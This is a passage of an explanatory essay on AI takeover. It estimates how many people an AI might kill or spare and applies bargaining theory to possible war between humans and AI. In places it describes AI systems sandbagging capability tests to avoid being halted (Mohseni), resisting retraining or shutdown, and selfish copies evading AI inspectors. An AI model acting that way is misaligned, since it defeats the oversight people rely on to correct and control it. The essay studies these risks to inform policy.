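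| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average, if expansion hasn't killed everyone | 5% |

The estimate in the top row depends on how much AI systems would lose by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the delay would lose them well under one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to accept this loss, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%. He raises this to a 75% chance of avoiding mass death from this cause, because some systems might care a good deal and others might not want to expand fast.

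The right-hand column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26% of humanity to the expected death toll. In total, he expects about half of all people to die.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and says moderate disagreement about the numbers shouldn't change what anyone does. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance of mass death from industrial expansion to about 35%, and of something like extinction to about 25%. If his other numbers stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction would be about a third.

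The 85% depends heavily on trade with others who care about people, a motive that many readers will find strange. Greenblatt later put the chance that the systems would themselves care enough at only about 35%, and the rest comes from this trade. The trading partners might be aliens whom the systems eventually meet, or civilisations they could never contact. Trade without contact, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do, is known as acausal trade. In one form that Christiano suggests, people who kept control of their own AI could simulate systems that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A real system that had won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation.

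Soares says a closely related idea has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes adds that distant buyers might want many things, including frozen specimens of humanity, and that nothing makes living, free people their most likely request. Without trade, counting only the 35%, Greenblatt's method gives roughly a 70% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity, so his relative optimism depends mostly on his view of trade.

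### Earth, shelters or copies

An AI system could keep people alive without preserving anything they own. Greenblatt describes three levels of sparing people, and the table applies Ord's rate to Greenblatt's figures.

| What the system keeps | Delay | Share of reachable resources | What people still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a year | Under 1 in 5 billion | Land, homes, farms, wild nature |
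| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion | Their bodies and one another |
| Digital copies of people | About two days | About 1 in a trillion | Memories, and whatever world the copies run in |

The bottom row is the least certain. Greenblatt first suggested that copies might use about a trillionth of all resources, but he later wrote that scanning everyone would probably take about as long as moving everyone into shelters.

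A system willing to give up one part in 20 billion would build the shelters but would not preserve Earth. It would let the oceans boil or the farms freeze, and treat every house, field and temple as an obstacle, while looking after the people who had used them. Once its expansion was under way, it could be much more generous. Greenblatt estimates that giving people a whole star after a few decades would be a far smaller sacrifice than delaying the expansion at the start, and with 10²¹ stars in reach, that is clearly right.

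*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to think that life on such an allotment could be decent. Farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, and a mature AI system would have nothing to extract from people. Supporting people would also take only a fraction of the resources set aside for them. They would still own only what the system chose to leave them.

People disagree about whether the lowest level counts as survival. Greenblatt counts copying someone without consent as death unless that person would accept it on reflection, and he also counts it as death if nobody ever runs the copy. One reader observed that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded. Soares likewise doesn't think an AI spares people if it replaces them with improved versions. He suspects that a slight concern for "something kinda like humans" would lead an AI to do this.

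### A large share of Earth, a tiny share of everything

The claim that supporting people would take only a billionth of an AI's resources seems to conflict with how much of the planet people use. Bangladesh, the most crowded large country, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre of dry land. At that density, today's 8.3 billion people (a figure from the legal-affairs site Lawfare) would fill 6.4 million square kilometres, or 4.6% of the world's land. Counting Bangladesh's rivers lowers its density to about 1,100 and raises the share to 5.4%.

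That 5% already includes Bangladesh's farms, which cover most of the country and grow nearly all its rice. But those farms grow two or three crops a year in a warm, wet river delta, and little of the world's land can match that. Farming now takes up about a third of all land. A system that wanted to leave people living roughly as they do today would have to give up an amount of land between those two figures, as well as most of the electricity that existed when it started.

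Both claims can be true because growth turns a large early share into a short delay. Suppose a machine economy doubles every year, in proportion to the resources it starts with. If it leaves people a fixed share *s* of those resources, it starts with 1 − *s* of them and stays behind its other possible path by

log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) years.

| Share left to people at the start | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
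|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 days | 1 in 68 billion |
| One third | 7 months | 1 in 8.5 billion |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 1 in 1.5 billion |

A system that left people a third of the Earth would lose about two galaxies out of some 20 billion. This fits the guesses of a month to a year quite well, although Christiano and Greenblatt don't say they reached theirs this way. If the economy took five years to double, as data centres do at 15% growth, every delay would be five times as long. A system that left people 90% would then lose one part in 300 million, which is above Christiano's range.

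The formula treats all resources alike, but people live around the ports, power lines and chip plants that a new system would want most. It also leaves out heat. To keep the climate livable, a system would have to stop adding power on Earth at around 1,200 terawatts, only six doublings from today's energy use, and do any further expansion in space. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that starting from the Moon and Mercury instead of using up Earth might cause delays that are hard to avoid. Greenblatt replied that the delay should still be under three years, and probably under one.

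The fate of people alive at the time would depend entirely on that early period. A third of the land would then be a third of everything the system could reach, so it would have to hold back when the sacrifice seemed greatest. About 30 doublings later, the same land would be only a billionth of its holdings, but the system would have decided long before then whether to leave it to people.

### What would make sparing expensive

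The presence of a rival has the largest effect on how much an AI gives up by leaving people what they need. If two equal systems both double every year and one leaves people 5% of its resources, that one stays 5% smaller than the other. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, its share falls from 50% to 48.7%. That loss is more than 1% of everything, nearly a billion times what a system with no rival would lose by leaving people the same resources. The smaller system loses everything if the larger one wins outright.

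Two rivals could avoid this by agreeing that both would spare people, if each could check that the other complied. As one of Soares's readers noted, they could also agree to divide everything between themselves and leave nothing for people.

Impatience could have a similar effect. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, as an investor might, loses 0.4% of a project's value by starting a month late, about 250 million times the loss to a perfectly patient system. Greenblatt thinks a small motive would no longer be enough if a system lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of just 0.0012% a year causes a loss of one part in a million, so the argument that an AI would give up very little by leaving people what they need holds only if the AI is almost perfectly patient. He adds that an impatient system would gain less from a takeover that took years,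 and would be readier to accept a deal from people.

Greenblatt assumes relative caring, in which the system spends some fraction of its resources on people however rich it becomes. One reader objected that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A system that cared about people in this absolute way would spare them only if it valued them more than the resources it would lose by doing so. A month's delay would lose it about 17 billion stars, or two for every living person, so it would have to value human survival above all of those stars to accept the delay.

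Greenblatt agrees that a system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people. He expects many systems to have other motives, because people do. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to ignore scale as people do, since the same habit would damage its other abilities. That seems too strong, because someone who keeps a rule against killing bystanders can still do arithmetic. But it is unknown whether training would produce such a rule and whether the rule would last, and the disagreement depends more on this than on any estimate of delay.

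A system might also care in the right way and still not act. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work. This may be the best explanation of the 41 stones. A concern for living things in general sounds kinder, but it could take far more resources to act on. Protecting whales and chimpanzees as well as people would mean protecting whole ecosystems, which shelters couldn't do.

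### What evidence could bear on this

An experiment could test whether an AI agent would give up a fixed amount or a fixed share of its resources to spare people. Researchers could give agents a simulated project with a budget and a village in its way. Going around the village would always cost a thousandth of the budget, which would vary from 10,000 to 10 million. An agent that valued the village at a fixed 50 units would go around it when that cost 10 and clear it when that cost 10,000. An agent willing to spend a fixed share of its budget would make the same choice in both cases. Adding a second agent that competed for the same contracts would show how much of this concern remained under competition.

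Such results would need careful interpretation, because developers train their models to appear considerate, the agents might recognise a test, and no test could offer them anything on the scale of a galaxy. Yudkowsky makes a related argument that we can learn little from an easygoing friend's lack of interest in ruling the universe, because the friend has never had the chance. The same caution applies to a model that has always treated villages kindly.

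Other parts of the question are easier to study. Engineers can estimate how quickly industry could leave Earth and how long it would take to build shelters for billions of people. If doubling times are long or the move into space is slow, an AI would lose more by sparing Earth than these guesses suggest. Researchers can also observe how many developers are close together at the frontier and whether they can verify one another's promises. If a single patient system were far ahead of everyone else, its loss from sparing Earth would be close to Christiano's range, but if several systems were a few weeks apart, the loss could be large enough to outweigh a fairly strong concern for people.

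## Whether wanting different things would keep the peace

Countries that want the same territory settle most of their disputes without a war, so competing wants don't by themselves explain why wars happen. If an AI system wanted power stations and people wanted farms, each side could take what it wanted, and there would seem to be little left to fight over. To judge whether this would keep the peace, we need to know why bargaining sometimes fails, and whether it could still fail between two sides that want different things.

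### Why a deal should beat a war

Wars destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war, because both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever division the fighting would produce. An explanation of a war therefore has to cover what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, as well as the attacker's expectation of gain.

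Goldstein applies Fearon's model to people and AI systems. Two sides, A and B, divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. A wins with probability *p*, so war gives A an average of *p*(1 − *d*) and B an average of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides prefer peace if A's share *x* satisfies

*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

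These divisions are the bargaining range. If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width always equals *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

A peaceful division can still be very bad for one side. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of the resources at stake, people would keep only 1% to 6% of those resources and would still prefer that to fighting.

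Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger system would lose almost nothing by fighting, so it would have little reason to bargain.

### Farmland for people, power sites for an AI

The two sides in this model want the same pot. Now suppose the pot consists of farmland and power sites. People place 0.8 of the total value on the farmland and 0.2 on the power sites, while an AI system places 0.1 and 0.9. These invented numbers fit the earlier finding that an AI system would want electricity far more than soil.

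If each side takes what it values most, people get 80% of the total value by their own measure, and the AI gets 90% by its own. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. On average, the AI would get 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% from fighting, and people would get 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Both would do much worse by fighting, so wanting different things makes peace much more attractive than it would be if they wanted the same things.

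However, unlike farmland, power sites let their owner build more machines and weapons. Suppose that holding these sites raises the AI's chance of winning to 99%. The table shows what the AI would get by attacking, compared with 0.9 for keeping the deal.

| AI's chance of winning | War destroys 20% | War destroys 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, before it holds the power sites | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 99%, after it holds them | 0.79 | 0.94 |

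Attacking beats the deal only in the bottom right cell. With a 99% chance of winning, the AI does better by attacking if the war would destroy less than about 9% of the pot.

By then the AI already holds the power sites, so it could gain only the farmland from a war, and it values that at 0.1. Peace therefore lasts only while the AI expects to lose more than that by fighting. If it valued the farmland at 0.001, even a 1% chance of defeat would deter it. In this example, people are quite safe from an AI that has almost no interest in their farmland, but they are safe from a mildly interested one only if war is destructive.

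A war might destroy very little that the AI values. Goldstein points out that biological weapons may have no effect on AI systems. A pathogen could kill most people without damaging any power stations. The AI's need for people to run those stations would restrain it only until robots could do the work.

### Deals that change who would win

If a war would destroy 5% of the pot, people could foresee that the AI would attack after they handed over the power sites, leaving them with about 0.01 on average. Fighting at once would give them 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29, so they might attack first. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it.

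A larger concession could solve the problem in this example. If the AI also received 41% of the farmland, the deal would be worth 0.941 to it, slightly more than it could get by attacking. People would keep the other 59%, worth 0.47 to them, so they would prefer this to fighting first. But this works only if the AI's power then stops growing. If its chance of winning rose to 99.9% and war would destroy only 1%, it would need about 90% of the farmland to stay peaceful. People's share would then be worth 0.08 to them, and if they had expected this, they would have fought at the start.

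*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down, and that bargaining over things that affect future power can produce such shifts. One of Powell's examples is the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took from Syria in 1967. Whichever side held it would have a military advantage in any later dispute.

Goldstein sees two similar issues between people and AI systems. One is whether AI systems may improve themselves, since even limited permission would give them some extra power. The other is whether people keep an off-switch. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and people who gave it up would lose their main protection. Fearon observes that opponents can often use side payments to compensate each other when a disputed issue is hard to divide. But a side payment doesn't solve this problem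 if the stronger party can take it back later.

### The speed of a power shift

Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining on people because developers can train them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve later ones. A side that is losing ground may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from getting a weapon that would have changed the balance of power between the two countries.

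Fearon thinks a shift in power doesn't explain war by itself, because the rising side could offer concessions while it is still weak. Whether it can offer enough depends on how quickly its power grows.

Suppose people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 every year for ten years. If they fight, the winner gets the pot for the remaining years, but the war permanently shrinks it by a fifth. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war fought in the first year and a 90% chance of winning one fought later.

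- If people fight at once, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 5.6 over the ten years.
- If they wait, the AI could give them the whole pot in the first year. After that, it wouldn't accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, so people could get at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52.

The AI can't offer enough in the first year to make up for what people will lose later, so people fight. But if the AI's chance of winning rises by only six percentage points a year, people who accept the whole pot in the first year would still have a 64% chance of winning if they fought in the second. They would expect 1 + 9 × 0.64 × 0.8, or 5.61, slightly more than they would get by fighting at once. The AI can therefore keep the peace one year at a time.

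Goldstein cites later work by Fearon with a similar conclusion, that rational rivals may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. In this example, how fast the AI can gain power without causing a war depends on how far ahead people look. If the two sides were dividing the pot for a hundred years, people would fight if the AI's chance of winning rose by more than about half a percentage point a year. Even a shift slow enough to prevent war could leave people with a small share, because each year's deal would reflect the AI's power that year.

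### Misjudging who would win

The bargaining range can also disappear because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side overestimates its own chance, there may be no deal that gives both as much as they expect from war. With *d* at 0.2, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 1.25. If people and an AI each thought they had a 65% chance, the total would be 1.3 and no deal would satisfy both.

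Goldstein thinks people may be especially overconfident, because many assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools. If people were certain of winning, they would offer the AI at most 0.2 of the pot, and an AI that thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning would expect to do better by fighting.

Such mistakes are also hard to correct. Countries can study their rivals' past wars and count their tanks, but nobody has fought an AI system, and nobody can calculate a chance of victory from a score on a multiple-choice test. People and AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Both have reason to bluff, since a side that admitted its weakness would get a worse deal. Fearon considers this incentive one of the main causes of war between rational opponents.

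Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows how the tests could fail. If people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system would have reason to do badly on the tests, even if it meant people no harm. It would only need to value continuing to operate and be able to hide its ability without losing much. The tests would then miss the systems they were meant to find, and catching a system underperforming on purpose would not prove that it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against using capability alone to decide whether to halt AI development.

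### No AI cities to spare

Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. The table gives his example of a choice between total and limited war. Each cell lists the people's result first.

| | AI fights a total war | AI limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| People limit the war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both limit the war, but a side that limits it alone gets nothing. So it would make sense for people to limit the war only if they thought there was at least an even chance that the AI would too.

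Enemies can't always discuss this, so they rely on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. These limits usually work because they apply to both sides. A country can spare its enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will do the same.

AI systems may have no cities, and if any copy can fight, they may have no civilians either. People would then have no similar targets they could spare in return for the safety of their own families. Goldstein suggests three ways to make the situation more symmetrical.

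- Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate.
- Governments could publish a list of what they would destroy in return for each kind of attack, such as a particular computing cluster for a particular city. This adapts a proposal that the physicist Leo Szilard made for the nuclear age.
- People could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any fighting would be about its borders.

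Antarctica is easy to offer because almost nobody lives there, but it has little that an AI system would want. The cold would help with cooling, but much of the continent gets no sunlight for months, and it has no chip plants or large power stations. An AI system would need to trade for most of its equipment or keep its main sites elsewhere. A territory with good power sites would be far more attractive, but it would also make the AI system much stronger, so people would face the same commitment problem as before. A territory like Antarctica would probably do more to mark out who owns what than to give an AI system what it wants.

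### Trade, tax or theft

Even an AI system that could easily take what people have might do better to leave them working. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), a newer version of the 2025 paper on rulers and bandits, starts with a superintelligence that makes paperclips and needs zinc. People own the zinc, and the superintelligence doesn't care about them. Thompson then considers four situations in which it has progressively more power over them.

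1. People can punish theft. The AI trades if their threat is credible, meaning that they would lose more by ignoring a theft than by punishing it. If a theft cost them 10 and punishment cost 6, they would punish it. If punishment cost 12, the threat would be empty and the AI would steal.
2. People can't punish the AI, but they can move to land controlled by a rival AI. Each AI then takes only a moderate share, because people would leave if it took more.
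3. People can't punish the AI or leave. It still does better to tax them than to take everything, provided it cares enough about future zinc.
4. The AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing no more than they need themselves. If the AI wants more zinc, and is patient enough, it has to pay in advance.

In the third situation, let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets each year from a moderate tax. Let *δ* be the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. It chooses the tax if

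*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI needs a *δ* of at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose credible punishments, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. Designing AI systems to care only about the near future might therefore backfire, because a powerful short-sighted system would have no reason to preserve people's ability to produce. This concern applies mainly to systems that want a great deal quickly, since a short-sighted system with a small task might take very little.

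### When people have nothing to sell

Thompson's third situation assumes that theft reduces the AI's later income, because people stop producing. But an AI would clear the land if its own machines yielded more there than the tax did. If they yielded 50 a year, *s* would be 50 and the formula would require *δ* to be at least 60/50, or 1.2, so even a very patient AI would clear the land.

Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people's work valuable, since the AI's processing power might be more useful for other work than for mining zinc. As in the labour market, comparative advantage would not help people once the AI could cheaply build more machines.

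The other protections also depend on the AI wanting something from people. If it doesn't want their output, it won't pay them in advance to produce more, and rival AI systems won't compete to attract them. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to pollute less, and that greater damage would give them more reason to find the money. But greater damage would not give them anything the AI wanted. People could offer land or energy they still owned, but a much stronger system could take those.

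Mohseni examines the same problem by comparing the deal people would get with their lives before AI. The paper uses the biologists' term mutualism for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. It asks whether exchange alone could keep people better off if the AI didn't care about them. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people. Let *h* be the share of all resources people need to be as well off as before AI, and *m* the share that keeps their labour and institutions working. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if

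*θ* < 1 − max(*h*, *m*).

Suppose AI made resources four times as productive in human hands. Under the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, people would then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. If *m* were below a quarter, a mutually beneficial deal would be possible until the AI could produce 75% of its output without people. This condition doesn't include the AI's capability, so a brilliant system that depended on human crews could still be a good partner, while a less capable one that ran its own power stations might not be. Competition between AI systems could raise people's share, but only up to 1 − *θ*, which falls to zero as the systems become independent of people.

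Even when a deal that is good for people is possible, they may not get it. An AI with strong bargaining power would offer only enough to keep them working or to make them prefer the deal to a fight. Either amount could be less than they had before AI.

Once the AI no longer needs people, Mohseni finds that they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them or they can impose large costs on it. In the extreme case where the AI has all the bargaining power and people can impose no costs, the weight it must place on human welfare is more than

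*κ* / (*κ* + *u*′),

where *κ* is what the AI can produce with each unit of resources and *u*′ is what an extra unit is worth to people at their old standard of living. In the example above, *u*′ is about 1.5. If *κ* is 10, the required weight is about 87%, and if *κ* is 1,000, it is about 99.9%. Mohseni warns that such percentages depend on the units one chooses, but the weight approaches 100% in any units if *κ* grows without limit and *u*′ doesn't.

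That conclusion holds only if the AI has an open-ended goal and its ability to use resources improves faster than people's. If both improved at the same rate, with the same values for *κ* and for the productivity of resources in human hands, the required weight would stay at about 73%. Like Yudkowsky, Mohseni argues that growth gives an uncaring AI no reason to satisfy people, however little they need.

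Mohseni also considers the possibility that an AI would simply leave people alone. If it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people or outbidding them, they would be no better or worse off when bargaining failed. The argument that people would be harmed therefore depends on the AI wanting some of the land, energy or materials they use. Wanting different things could protect people even without trade, but only if the two sides also needed different resources to get what they wanted. An AI with no interest in wheat could still harm people by buying up the gas used to make fertiliser.

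### Policies for three kinds of AI

The three main views about what AI systems would value favour different policies.

| If AI systems would | A suitable policy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Want almost everything | Slow the growth of their capabilities and keep some power sites in human hands | Some developers or governments don't take part |
| Have no use for most human assets | Reserve land, energy and essential supplies for people | Nobody can enforce the reserve |
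| Buy what they need | Give AI systems property and contract rights, and give people a share of the wealth | People have nothing left to sell, or courts lose their power |

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving AI systems rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under today's law, a company owns its AI system and may switch it off or retrain it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable system would have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to shut it down. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

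Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would solve this. People couldn't convincingly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and it would help one side only by harming the other. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A treaty between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since a breach might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. But courts can enforce small agreements, such as one to exchange computing time for a cancer cure. Many such agreements could make continued peace worth more than an attack.

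Suppose trade with people is worth 5 units a year to an AI that discounts the future by 5% a year, so that trade continuing forever is worth 100 units to it today. If an attack would bring 60 units and end the trade, the AI keeps the peace. But if it learns to do most of the work itself and the value of trade falls to 2 units a year, continued trade is worth only 40 units and the AI attacks. Mohseni objects to relying on legal rights for this reason, and notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems so capable that they might not need anything from people.

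Property could also give AI systems something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal penalties achieves little while they already expect to be switched off. A system that owned data centres and bank accounts could be fined, and its property might partly substitute for the cities that AI systems lack. But an AI paid in computing power could use it to become stronger. Rights would therefore work best if they started early and limited what AI systems could buy.

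Reserving land and energy would protect farmers from higher bidders as long as governments could enforce the reserve. The two-good example shows that people would also have reason to keep some assets because an AI wants them, even if they have little use for those assets themselves. Suppose people keep a quarter of the power sites, and this is enough to hold the AI's chance of winning a war at 70%. The AI's share is then worth 0.675 to it, more than the 0.665 it could expect from a war that destroyed only 5%, so it stays peaceful. People value their own share at 0.85. If they had reserved only the farmland, which they value far more than the power sites, the AI would have attacked.

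Limits on capability growth address the danger of rapid power shifts more directly. Goldstein suggests capping the rate of growth and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the ten-year example, a cap of six points a year would avoid a war, so people would not need to stop AI progress entirely. But defining such a cap in an example is much easier than measuring an AI system's real chance of winning a war. Countries that slowed down could also fall behind those that didn't.

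In Mohseni's model, people halt AI development if they expect a worse deal later than they have now, even when both sides could gain by continuing. If an AI could bind itself to future terms, it would remove this reason to halt. Mohseni advises building such commitments while people can still stop the transition, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater power. But the commitment would need to hold against a system that might eventually outwit whoever enforced it.

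Another approach is to increase total resources so much that nobody needs to fight over them. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, imagines AI helping to increase the world's resources 1,000-fold. If two rivals start with half the resources each, an equal division makes both 1,000 times as rich. A rival who takes 90% becomes 1,800 times as rich, which most people would not find much better. Fighting for the larger share could prevent any growth, so sharing looks attractive.

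How attractive an equal division looks depends on what the rivals want. Suppose one of them values each doubling of its wealth equally. An equal division gives it about 10 doublings and a 90% share gives it about 10.8, so it should try for 90% only if the chance of losing all the growth is less than 8%. A system that maximises paperclips values every unit equally. It would get 900 units instead of 500, so it would accept a risk of up to 44%. Drexler's argument is much stronger for people, companies and governments than for an AI with an open-ended goal, though it could still help keep rival governments from racing to build such an AI. Drexler notes that some rivals want power over others and that unequal wealth raises security concerns, but he thinks defences could keep the peace between unequal sides.

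These policies would also have to work for many AI systems at once. Mohseni's model includes selfish copies, which leave nothing for people and therefore grow faster. They spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that well-behaved systems leave for people. If that share is 5%, and inspectors take 40% of a selfish system's resources when they catch it, a 10% chance of being caught isn't enough, because the expected penalty is only 4%. A 20% chance raises it to 8%, and the selfish systems die out. But if the inspectors are AI systems drawn from the same population, this works only while selfish systems make up less than 37.5% of it. Above that level, too few honest inspectors remain to stop the selfish systems from taking over.

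The benefits of human leverage might not reach everyone either. If an AI can buy the same input from several groups of people, they undercut one another until none gains from the sale. A small group that controlled all the advanced chips could demand much more. In one of Mohseni's examples, such a group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else depends much earlier on the AI caring about them. A company or government that held the last power sites an AI needed could use them to protect everyone or only itself.
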